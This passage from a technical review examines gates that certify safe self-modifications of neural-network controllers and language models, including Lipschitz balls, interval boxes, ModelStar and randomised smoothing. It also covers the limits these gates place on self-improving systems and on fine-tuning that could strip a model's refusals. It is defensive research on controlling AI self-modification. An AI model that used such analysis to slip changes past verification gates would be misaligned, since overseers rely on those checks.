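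The other fifteen configurations combined standard classifiers, such as random forests and support vector machines, with three sets of features. One set had 13 summary statistics, including the norms of the weight matrices and the average time constant, another had all 240 raw parameters, and the third had both. With 1,000 training examples each, the classifiers reached sums between 49 and 89 for δ and between 64 and 112 for TPR. A deep network that classified its training examples perfectly reached sums of 52 for δ and 66 for TPR on the raw parameters. Scrivens concludes that all eighteen configurations fail the dual conditions.

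This verdict follows from the set-up for almost all of the classifiers. All but the retrained network and the adaptive gate kept a fixed threshold, and any gate whose δ stays at the same positive value has an infinite sum. Even a gate that accepted one unsafe change in a billion would fail. Testing the theorem would require tightening the gates over time and measuring how quickly their TPR fell. The theory paper comes closer to such a test. It tries 72 combinations of classifier, separation and δ, and finds no violation of the Hölder bound. Since the bound is a theorem, a violation could only have come from sampling error or a bug.

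The sums also look odd, because the 88 for δ and 112 for TPR in a linear classifier's row add to exactly 200, as do the 92 and 108 for a linear classifier on the simulated swimmer. If these were sums of rates, a gate that accepted everything for 200 steps would score 200 in both columns. The entries therefore seem to be counts of accepted unsafe and safe changes. If so, the first of these classifiers labelled every change safe, which would also explain why its training accuracy was 56.4%, almost exactly the 56% of changes that were safe. If the deep network faced the same mix, it accepted about 59% of the unsafe changes and 59% of the safe ones (own arithmetic), so it had learned nothing that carried over to new changes.

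The results are similar on the three MuJoCo bodies (the arm, the swimmer and the running robot), with all five classifiers failing on each. On the running robot, every classifier's total for unsafe changes was higher than its total for safe ones, for example 173 against 166 for logistic regression. Since 61% of the changes were safe, these gates did worse than a coin toss. This is evidence that those features and a few hundred examples carry little usable information about safety, but it doesn't show that no classifier could do the job.

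Scrivens then used artificial data in 50 dimensions, with safe and unsafe examples between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations apart. At a separation of 2, the best classifier had a δ of 0.185 and a TPR of 0.864. The preprint compares the ceiling of 95 for this case with a "ball utility" of 500, which is just the number of steps. The artificial data contain no controller and no margin, and unsafe examples occur in every region of the space, so a ball drawn there would also have a positive δ.

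### Gates that run the changed controller

Three more gates came from safe reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error under safety constraints. These gates simulate the changed controller instead of only reading its parameters. Scrivens ran them for 200 steps, once with shortened simulations and once with the full oracle. The table gives the totals for unsafe and safe changes.

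| Gate | Short runs: unsafe | Safe | Full oracle: unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 17 | 49 | 0 | 37 |
| Lyapunov function | 34 | 108 | 52 | 37 |
| Safety shield | 54 | 146 | 0 | 78 |
| Lipschitz ball, changes of the same size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz ball, changes sized to fit | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

With short runs, the shield's totals again add up to 200, so it seems to have accepted every change. With the full oracle, the shield and the first gate accepted no unsafe change, but Scrivens discounts this result because they were in effect running the oracle. That objection is fair when the aim is to save oracle calls. However, the ball's 500 acceptances come from a run of 500 steps with much smaller changes, while no other gate in the table could have accepted more than 200.

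### The ball is a decision rule too

The theorem assumes that P⁺ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P⁻, meaning that any set of feature values with positive probability among safe changes also has positive probability among unsafe ones. A gate that accepts some safe changes must then accept some unsafe ones, so δ = 0 implies TPR = 0. Scrivens proves this and contrasts this result with the ball verifier, which has δ = 0 and a positive TPR.

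But the ball is also a rule that takes numbers describing a network and outputs "accept" or "reject". If its Lipschitz constant is valid, the ball is a region of parameter space that contains safe changes with positive probability and no unsafe ones. The theorem's assumption therefore fails in parameter space. If it held there, it would rule out the ball along with every other gate. The theorem and the ball are compatible only because the theorem covers gates that receive less information than the ball does.

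The assumption fails completely for raw parameters, because a deterministic oracle labels every parameter vector either safe or unsafe. In the earlier two-parameter network, for example, the safe settings are exactly those inside a circle of radius 1, so the rule "accept if θ₁² + θ₂² < 1" has δ = 0 and TPR = 1. A classifier given both parameters could learn something close to this rule, but one given only θ₂ could not, because every value of θ₂ between −1 and 1 occurs in both safe and unsafe networks. The theorem holds for such a gate.

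Ten of the fifteen standard configurations used all 240 raw parameters, alone or with the summary statistics, so the theorem doesn't explain their failure. More likely, 1,000 examples are too few to learn a complicated boundary in 240 dimensions. The theorem may well apply to the five that used only the 13 summary statistics, since very different controllers can share the same norms and averages. Those statistics don't include the distance from θ0. A classifier that used only that distance, with a cut-off at r, would be equivalent to the ball verifier.

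One of Scrivens's three arguments for the assumption is that if safe and unsafe changes were separable, the rule separating them would be a perfect oracle and nobody would need a gate. But the simulator is already such an oracle, and the gate is needed because the simulator is slow. Another argument is that every neighbourhood in feature space contains both kinds of change. The paper refers to an appendix for the full geometric argument, but the appendix doesn't contain it, and in parameter space the claim contradicts the ball's soundness proof.

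The remaining defence is empirical. On the three MuJoCo bodies, the average features of safe and unsafe changes differed by only 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations. But a difference in averages is a poor measure of overlap. For example, if a network with one parameter w is safe exactly when w lies between −1 and 1, and changes are distributed symmetrically around zero, safe and unsafe changes have the same average, but a gate that can read w can tell them apart without error.

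The theory paper's list of exceptions partly supports this conclusion, since it allows that a classifier may succeed if developers first restrict changes to a region verified in advance. The ball differs from a classifier in how one justifies the acceptance region. A proof can establish that a region contains no unsafe network, while a classifier's training examples can only suggest it. The paper's result is therefore a reason to prove properties of a gate where possible. It limits gates whose features mix safe and unsafe changes, but does not show that classification must always fail.

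### Changes of the same size

Scrivens answers the objection that the ball covers only a fixed set of scenarios by saying that both kinds of gate face the same test, with changes drawn from the same distributions. But the summary table in Scrivens's second preprint shows that the experiments used different distributions, with noise levels (σ) of 0.01 to 0.2 for the learned gates and a much smaller, adjusted level for the ball.

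At σ = 0.01, the ball accepted nothing, while the learned gates accepted some safe changes but also many unsafe ones. The ball's 500 safe acceptances came at σ = 0.00033, where no change was unsafe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done as well. A classifier trained on changes of that size would have had no unsafe examples to learn from, and would presumably have accepted everything too.

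Both preprints list this situation among the cases their results do not cover. Scrivens writes that no gate is needed if the system is far from any safety boundary and all the changes stay within a safe region. The run of 500 acceptances fits that description. A more useful comparison would use changes of intermediate size, some inside the ball and some outside, with enough unsafe ones to measure δ for both gates.

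### Acceptances are not improvements

The dual conditions measure usefulness by summing true positive rates, which reflect how often a gate accepts safe changes but not what those changes achieve. A system that switches back and forth between two networks inside one ball would keep having its changes accepted forever without getting better. The ball verifier's 500,000 acceptances in a million steps would all produce networks within r of the verified one, so performance could improve only slightly.

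Requiring the acceptance probabilities to sum to infinity is also a very weak condition. At σ = 0.01, the ball's chance of accepting a random change is about 10⁻²⁶⁸. Even that sums to infinity over infinitely many steps, so the ball formally meets both conditions while practically never accepting anything. Scrivens describes the requirement as the weakest one that still excludes useless gates, and argues that a stricter one would be even harder for classifiers to meet. That is true of classifiers with a limited Rényi divergence, but a stricter requirement would also show that the ball depends on changes being small.

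The comparison also depends on the size of the changes. One accepted change at σ = 0.01 typically moves the controller about 21 times as far as the ball allows in total (own arithmetic). A learned gate that accepts 87 such changes may improve the controller more than a ball that accepts half a million tiny ones, or it may not improve it at all, since random changes don't tend to improve anything. Drawing new balls avoids the distance limit, but each one requires the oracle, and the utility measure doesn't count that use. A fair comparison would give the learned gate the same number of oracle calls, to label new examples or to check the changes it classifies with the least confidence.

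### A proof that may not hold

Scrivens also considers whether a ball with an estimated Lipschitz constant is any more certain than a classifier with a low error rate, and replies that the two fail for different reasons. A classifier with overlapping features can never reach δ = 0 with a positive TPR, however good its data. The ball reaches it as soon as someone finds a valid L, which is an unsolved engineering problem.

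The distinction is sound for future work, but it doesn't help a developer who has to run a gate today. A ball whose radius comes from 300 trial changes is a cut-off fitted to data, and its false acceptance rate is unknown. The six unsafe controllers accepted in the arm experiment show that this rate can be above zero in practice. A classifier tested on fresh labelled changes at least has a measured error rate, with a confidence interval, for changes of that kind.

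### Gates that collect more evidence

No published paper seems to respond to the theorem directly. The closest is *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), whose revised version discusses the same tension without citing Scrivens. Its gate runs the current and the changed system on fresh test cases and accepts the change only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. Each comparison gets a share of a fixed error budget, so the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the system stays below a chosen level.

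Wu and colleagues state that this kind of lifetime guarantee does not by itself stop improvement. They prove a narrower limit, that the expected number of acceptances is finite if the likelihood ratio of the evidence in each test can never exceed some fixed number M. In the notation used above, ℓ ≤ M gives TPR ≤ M·δ, so a finite sum of δs forces a finite sum of TPRs. Unlike Scrivens's theorem, this result also covers slow schedules. They present it as a general fact about repeated testing and connect it to a 2021 study by Feng and co-workers of approval rules for medical software updates, which found that the power to approve good updates declines as the error budget runs down. This connection weakens Scrivens's claim that combining bounded risk with unbounded usefulness has no precedent in hypothesis testing.

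In their simulations, a fixed amount of evidence quickly became inadequate as the error level grew stricter. With at most 512 observations, their test detected a weak improvement 28.7% of the time at an error level of 5%. At the much stricter level reserved for the tenth test, the detection rate fell to 4.6%, and no test could have achieved a rate above 14.6%.

Collecting more evidence for each successive change avoids the limit. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many observations are enough. Suppose a gate uses fresh scenarios to measure the margin by which a changed network's safety score exceeds the threshold, and this margin averages at least 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. With a total error budget of 5%, about 1,500 observations are enough to give the first change at least an even chance of acceptance, and about 8,100 are enough for the millionth (own arithmetic). Under these assumptions,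 the gate satisfies both dual conditions without any Lipschitz constant. This is consistent with Scrivens's theorem, because growing evidence pushes the Rényi divergence past any fixed bound.

Such a gate has to run every changed network thousands of times, so it loses the ball's one clear advantage, a check that takes little compute. It also certifies only an average, and Wu and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not bound catastrophic losses in rare cases. The test cases must also represent the situations the system will meet.

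An accepted change can alter how representative the gate's data are. Sengupta's gate for self-modifying agents uses the same shrinking shares of an error budget and corrects for how an edit changes the conditions under which the gate evaluates it, but Wu and colleagues note that no one has proved this combination safe. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which concerns the software around a language model, also gives a validation rule with a high-probability guarantee, and the rule requires new reference data after every adopted change.

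## Certified regions of other shapes

A ball has the same radius in every direction, so the most sensitive direction limits all the others. Suppose a network has two parameters, and its safety score changes by 10 per unit of the first and by 0.1 per unit of the second. With a margin of 1, the first parameter can move by 0.1 on its own, and the second by 10. The Lipschitz constant for both together is √(10² + 0.1²), just over 10, so the ball's radius is just under 0.1. Within the ball, the second parameter can move only about a hundredth as far as it safely could on its own.

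Two other regions suit this network better. One requires 10 times the size of the first change plus 0.1 times the size of the second to stay below 1, so the two changes share a budget. The other is a box, which gives each parameter its own fixed limits. The table compares them (the example and arithmetic are this report's own).

| Region | First parameter alone | Second parameter alone | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
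| Ball | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Shared budget | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| Largest safe box | 0.05 | 5 | 1 |

A box gives more room than a ball only when some parameters matter much less than others. If a network has 240 parameters and is equally sensitive to all of them, the largest safe box is a cube inscribed in the ball. A single parameter can move about 15 times as far in the ball as in the cube (own arithmetic).

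### A budget for each group of parameters

Developers can divide a network's parameters into groups, such as its layers, and find a Lipschitz constant for each. Let u_k be the change to group k and L_k its constant. The gate accepts the modification if

L₁‖u₁‖ + L₂‖u₂‖ + … + L_K‖u_K‖ < m.

This is sound because the groups can be changed one at a time. Changing group k shifts the behaviour by at most L_k‖u_k‖, so all the changes together shift it by less than the margin.

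However, by the time group k changes, the groups before it already have their new values. L_k must be valid for those values too, so it is not enough to test each group with all the others fixed at their original values. For example, a network with output a·w might be verified at a = w = 0. Changing both parameters to 2 gives an output of 4, but changing either one alone has no effect, so separate tests would suggest that both constants are zero and the budget is unlimited. LoRA has a similar structure. Training usually starts with the matrix B at zero, so changing A has no effect until B changes too.

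Scrivens estimated a separate constant for each group in four obstacle-course controllers. The table lists the group with the largest radius in each controller.

| Controller | Parameters | Group | Group's radius | Compared with the full ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 12 units | 240 | time constants | 0.987 | 37 times |
| Recurrent, 48 units | 2,688 | time constants | 0.362 | 9 times |
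| Feedforward, 16 units per layer | 386 | first layer's biases | 0.048 | 3.4 times |
| Feedforward, 32 units per layer | 1,282 | first layer's biases | 0.024 | 4.3 times |

The factor of 37 applies only if the time constants are the only parameters that change. They make up just 12 of the 240 parameters, and moving them by the full 0.987 uses up the whole margin. Scrivens suggests that developers might change only the time constants in transfer learning, which adapts a trained network to a new task. Ordinary training also changes the weights.

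The radius may be too large even for the time constants alone. The controller divides by each time constant, so if any of them is below 0.987, the ball contains a controller that divides by zero. Scrivens does not list the time constants' values.

The group constants also suggest that the direct estimate of the whole controller's constant may be too low. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, √(L₁² + … + L_K²) is a valid constant for all the groups together. For the 240-parameter controller, Scrivens gets 33.7 this way and 14.4 by direct estimate, and describes the first figure as 2.3 times too cautious. The 240 parameters fall naturally into five groups (input weights, recurrent weights, output weights, biases and time constants). If Scrivens used these five, the largest group constant must be at least 33.7/√5, or 15.1 (own arithmetic), which is more than 14.4. But no group's true constant can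 exceed the controller's, because a change to one group is also a change to the whole controller. In that case, the trials on the whole controller must have missed a steeper slope that the trials on a single group found.

### Boxes and locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues bound the network's behaviour over a whole region directly, without using a Lipschitz constant. They use a score for which lower is better, such as one minus the accuracy on an earlier task. A *locally invariant domain* is a connected region of parameter space that contains the current network and in which every network's average score over the earlier task's data distribution is at most a chosen limit.

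The current network alone satisfies this definition but allows no updates, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest such region. Searching through every possible shape is intractable, so they consider two simple ones:

- A *box* gives each parameter a lower and an upper limit.
- A *zonotope* is like a sheared box. It consists of a centre plus multiples of chosen direction vectors, with limits on each multiple.

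A zonotope can stretch along a direction in which several parameters change together. If the score depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, for example, raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. A zonotope can extend far in that direction, while a box must keep both changes small. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention both shapes but develop and test only boxes.

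#### Bounding every network in a box

*Interval bound propagation* bounds the outputs of all the networks in a box in a single calculation. For a fixed input, it finds the lowest and highest values that each unit in the first layer can take across all weights in the box. These intervals become the inputs to the second layer, and so on to the output.

If an input of 1 passes through a single ReLU unit whose incoming and outgoing weights each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the output lies between 0.81 and 1.21 (own example). To save time, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a formula based on the middle and half-width of each interval. Here it gives 1 ± (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01), or 0.79 to 1.21, which is slightly too wide. The formula never gives an interval that is too narrow. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network once. It requires activation functions that never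 fall as their input rises, such as ReLU and tanh. GELU dips before it rises, so it needs extra treatment.

The main weakness is that interval arithmetic doesn't account for how units are related. Suppose two units always share the same value, between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the bounds get looser in deeper and wider networks. Changes to early layers pass through the most layers, so the weights there get the narrowest intervals. In a deep network, these intervals can be so narrow that the early layers can barely be changed.

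To certify accuracy, one compares the lowest possible score for each example's correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class's score is still the highest, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that pass is a lower bound on the accuracy of every network in the box.

#### Searching for a large box

A larger box gives later training more freedom, but its certified accuracy is lower. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues balance the two by working with the expression

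size of the box + λ·(limit − bound on the score),

where λ is never negative and acts as a price for breaking the limit. A *primal-dual* search alternates between two steps. One adjusts the sides of the box to increase the expression. The other raises λ if the bound exceeds the limit and lowers it if there is room to spare. This needs a score with a slope, so the search uses the soft accuracy described earlier.

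Both printed update rules have the wrong sign, and would shrink the box and lower the penalty when the limit is broken. This is probably a misprint, since the search relies on an existing software library. It can't invalidate a certificate in any case, because a separate calculation checks the true accuracy bound after the search.

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one run of 1,000 steps, the box kept growing, but the boxes that left the most room for learning a second task appeared early. The search had widened the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes during the search and certify each one. Later training can use the saved box closest to the proposed network, or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

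#### Keeping an update inside the box

The Lipschitz gate rejects a network that lies outside its ball. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead project the network back into the box by moving every parameter that is outside its interval to the nearest endpoint. This takes two comparisons per parameter, so it can run after every training step. The resulting network is certified regardless of the training method or data, even if someone chose the data to cause harm. They suggest that the publisher of an open language model could use such a region to let others fine-tune the model without losing its original safeguards.

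If the network learns several tasks in turn, it must stay in the boxes for all the earlier ones. The intersection of two boxes is a box no larger than either, so the network's room to change runs out over time. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can avoid this by keeping some of the old data and using it to compute a new box around the current network that protects all the earlier tasks, much as ball chaining verifies a new centre and draws a new ball.

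#### From a sample to a distribution

The certified accuracy on a sample may be higher than the accuracy on the distribution it came from. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality, explained earlier. For 95% confidence, one subtracts 1.2 percentage points for a sample of 10,000 examples and 8.7 points for a sample of 200, the number they draw per task from their stored data (own arithmetic). The worst case for each example depends on the box, not on any particular network in it, so a single subtraction covers every network in the box.

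The developer has to fix the box before drawing the sample, as with the robot's scenarios. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for examples held out from training, but their printed algorithm uses the same data for training and for the search. A strict guarantee would need a fresh sample for the final check. If a developer might later use any of ten saved boxes, the allowance also has to cover all ten, which raises it from 1.2 to 1.6 points for 10,000 examples (own arithmetic).

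### How large the certified networks were

The only experiment that certified changes to a whole network used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues divided the ten digits into five pairs and trained a network on one pair after another. The network had two convolutional layers, with about 1,800 parameters between them (own arithmetic), and one dense layer. They compared three versions of the problem:

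- The network knows which pair an image belongs to and has to choose between two digits. All the methods designed to prevent forgetting learned the new pairs and remembered the old ones.
- The network has to say whether a digit is odd or even, without knowing the pair. Accuracy fell as the pairs accumulated, but the box method remembered the first pair better than the alternatives did.
- The network has to choose among all the digits seen so far. Accuracy fell here too, and the box method was competitive with the others.

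Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues plot most of the certified and actual accuracies instead of listing them, but they give figures for the accuracy lost to the certificate in the third version of the problem. A network confined to an ordinary box, which guarantees that it keeps its old skill, reached an average accuracy of only 20% on the second pair. Freezing 82.5% of the weights before the search raised this to 73%, because the search could then concentrate on the remaining weights. However, choosing which weights to freeze required data from the second pair. Without such data, the best average was 39%, and results varied widely between runs.

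For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they trained the 18-layer classifier ResNet18 on the first pair of classes and then changed only its final part, which turns the network's internal features into a class. If this part is a single linear layer, it has about 5,000 of the network's 11 million parameters (own arithmetic). The box method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives at telling animals from vehicles, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods actually achieved.

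The language experiments also certified only a final layer. In one, five commercial and open models turned texts into lists of numbers, which a linear layer used to detect hate speech. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained this layer on Jigsaw, a set of online comments, computed a box around it, and then fine-tuned it on five other datasets. In the other, they trained a layer to classify English texts as positive, neutral or negative and fine-tuned it on other languages. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than without the box, and in several cases it matched or exceeded that of a standard method that penalises changes to important weights. The certified lower limits on the old task were well above trivial values.

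They present these results as the first evidence that such guarantees can work in real systems built on language models. But the language models never changed, and the certified part was a linear classifier with at most a few thousand inputs. For such a layer, interval arithmetic is exact for each example, because every class has its own weights. It is still conservative over many examples, because the worst weights for one text are seldom the worst for another. The experiments therefore avoid the main difficulty, which is that the bounds loosen with depth, and they don't show that a box could protect a chatbot's refusals.

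### The earlier interval method

InterContiNet, the predecessor of this method, also keeps each weight in an interval. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) describes each interval by a centre and a radius. For every new task, the method first trains the centres with the radii fixed, then adjusts the radii. New intervals must lie within the old ones, so guarantees for earlier tasks remain valid.

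The two methods approach the limit from opposite sides. InterContiNet starts with intervals that may be too wide and shrinks them until the accuracy is high enough, so it finds an acceptable box but does not look for the largest. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that InterContiNet's intervals often collapse to almost nothing. They attribute this to loose bounds and note that its published experiments use learning rates from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000. InterContiNet also does not account for sample size.

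Over two MNIST tasks, ordinary training took 16 seconds. InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 to find the intervals, and the newer method took 43, including 13 for its search. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of their method's extra time to the search, but the search accounts for less than half of the 27 seconds the method adds to ordinary training (own arithmetic).

Wołczyk and colleagues also identify a problem that affects every method in this section. Some networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal values with averages collected during training. These averages change as the network learns, but the intervals apply only to the weights. A network can therefore stay inside its box or ball and still behave differently. A certificate is valid only if these averages stay fixed or are treated as parameters.

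### Tracking how the units depend on each other

Interval arithmetic is loose because it doesn't record which units depend on the same weights. Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, keep part of this information. They represent the possible outputs of a layer as a *star set*, which consists of a centre c and vectors v₁, v₂, …:

c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, with linear limits on the numbers α₁, α₂, ….

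Each α is the change to one weight, or to several weights that change together, and its vector gives the effect of that change on the layer's output. If only one layer changes and the input is fixed, the effect of each change is proportional to its size, so the star set is exact. Later linear layers transform the centre and the vectors. In the earlier example of two units that copy the same value, both units depend on the same α, so subtracting one from the other correctly gives zero.

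ReLU layers make the set's shape more complicated, so ModelStar encloses it in a slightly larger star set. At the output, it uses linear programming (a standard method for problems with linear constraints) to check whether any point in the enlarged set gives a wrong class a score at least as high as the correct class. If no point does, ModelStar certifies the image for every combination of weights in the box. Otherwise the result is undecided, because such a point may exist only in the enlarged set.

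Zubair and colleagues express the size of a change as a percentage of the difference between a layer's largest and smallest weights. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) later added ModelStar to a general verification tool and repeated some of the tests. The table gives results from both papers, with every weight in one layer changing independently. The last column is for Certificated-Robust, a 2020 method.

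| Network | Layer that changes | Weights in the layer | Largest change per weight | Images certified | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | first | 802,816 | 0.03% | 189 of 200 | 52 |
| MNIST, fully connected | fourth | 65,536 | 0.2% | 69 of 100 | 13 |
| MNIST, convolutional | fifth | 73,728 | about 0.03% | 20 of 20 | not applicable |
| VGG19, photographs | first fully connected | 102,760,448 | 0.01% | 15 of 20 | 8 |

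These percentages are small, but all the weights can change at once. If the weights in the first row range over 1 unit, each can move by 0.0003, and moving all 802,816 that far gives a change of length 0.27 (own arithmetic). According to Tumlin and colleagues, a change of 0.2% per weight is about the error from rounding a layer to 8 bits. The second row therefore covers 8-bit rounding of that layer for 69 images, but not of the whole network.

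Zubair and colleagues also tested two small networks from aviation. One advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and the other predicts when a part will wear out. These networks had to satisfy safety properties, such as not advising a turn towards another aircraft, rather than output a correct class. ModelStar generally certified larger weight changes than the older method on the collision network, but took longer.

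When two layers change, the set is still exact at the first. At the second, the effects of the two changes multiply, so ModelStar must enclose the possible outputs in a larger star set. It still certified all 200 MNIST images for some small changes to the third and fourth layers, where the older method certified none. ModelStar can also be slow, taking an average of two hours per image for changes of 1% to VGG19's first fully connected layer. At that speed, 1,000 images would take 83 days (own arithmetic).

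ModelStar is mainly meant to check whether a network tolerates rounding, faulty hardware and deliberate tampering with its memory, so it doesn't search for a large box or pull updates back into one. But its certificate covers every weight setting in a box, including any reached by training. Someone could run ModelStar once on a set of test images and then accept any update that changes only the chosen layer and keeps each weight within its limits. Tumlin and colleagues report that their tool can't handle attention layers, so this would not yet work for language models.

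### Averaging over random weight noise

*Randomised smoothing* replaces the original safety score with an average whose slope is limited by construction. Let S(θ) be 1 if network θ passes the oracle and 0 if it fails. This score jumps at the safety boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The smoothed score S̄(θ) is the probability that the network passes after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every parameter.

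Moving θ a short distance shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so S̄ can't change much. For a direction v of length 1 and noise ε, its rate of change is the average of

S(θ + ε)·(v·ε)/σ².

Since S is always between 0 and 1, the average is largest if S is 1 wherever v·ε is positive and 0 elsewhere. That gives a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ, however abruptly S jumps. The limit doesn't depend on the network's architecture or number of parameters.

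A standard result gives a better radius. If S̄(θ0) = p, then S̄ stays above one half for every network within

r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The bound holds in every direction, including the steepest, which sampled Lipschitz constants can miss.

All 500 random changes to the robot controller at σ = 0.00033 were safe, so p is at least 0.994 with 95% confidence. This gives a radius of roughly 0.00033 × 2.51, or 0.00083, about a ninth of the radius Scrivens obtained from a sampled constant (own arithmetic). Unlike Scrivens's radius, it doesn't depend on guessing a safety factor.

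But the certificate covers only the averaged score. It establishes that, for every controller within 0.00083 of the verified one, more than half of that controller's noisy copies are safe, though the controller itself may not be. To benefit from the guarantee, a developer would have to deploy a randomly chosen noisy copy and accept some chance of failure, which could be as high as 10% if the modified controller is at half the certified radius (own arithmetic).

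*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal et al., 2022) applies smoothing to watermarks, where this limitation matters less. The owner of a network can mark it by training it to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs, but a thief may retrain the network to remove the mark. The owner can use smoothing to certify that small changes to the weights won't erase it. Because the owner chooses how to test for the mark, they can add noise to a suspect network many times and average the results, and the certificate applies to exactly that average.

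The certified radius is very small compared with the noise the network has to tolerate. In the test by Chen and colleagues described earlier, more than 90% of random changes at σ = 0.01 left Qwen2.5-7B's refusals intact. With p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.0128, while the noise has a length of about 870. Even a training step that moves each parameter by 0.00001 has a length of 0.87, 68 times the radius (own arithmetic). Smoothing gives valid certificates for large models, but ordinary fine-tuning would immediately leave the certified region.

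The table compares the regions. "Cost to check" is the cost for each new update once the region exists.

| Region | What one has to assume | Cost to build | Cost to check | Largest model tested | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ball | L is valid throughout the ball | oracle run, plus a proof or hundreds of trials to find L | one norm | 17,408 parameters with analytical constants; Qwen2.5-7B with sampled ones, 1.26 million parameters trainable | every network in the ball is safe on D |
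| Budget per group | each L_k stays valid when the other groups change | as for the ball, for every group | one norm per group | Qwen2.5-7B with sampled constants | every network within the budget is safe on D |
| Box from interval bounds | examples are a fresh random sample | 13 seconds for the small MNIST network | two comparisons per parameter | small MNIST network in full; only the final layers of larger models | average accuracy stays above a limit, with a stated confidence |
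| Box checked by ModelStar | only the chosen layers change | from under a second to two hours per image | two comparisons per changed weight | one VGG19 layer with 103 million weights | each certified image keeps its correct class |
| Ball from smoothing | noisy copies are independent random draws | hundreds of oracle runs or more | one norm | Qwen2.5-7B (own calculation) | averaged score stays above a limit, with a stated confidence |
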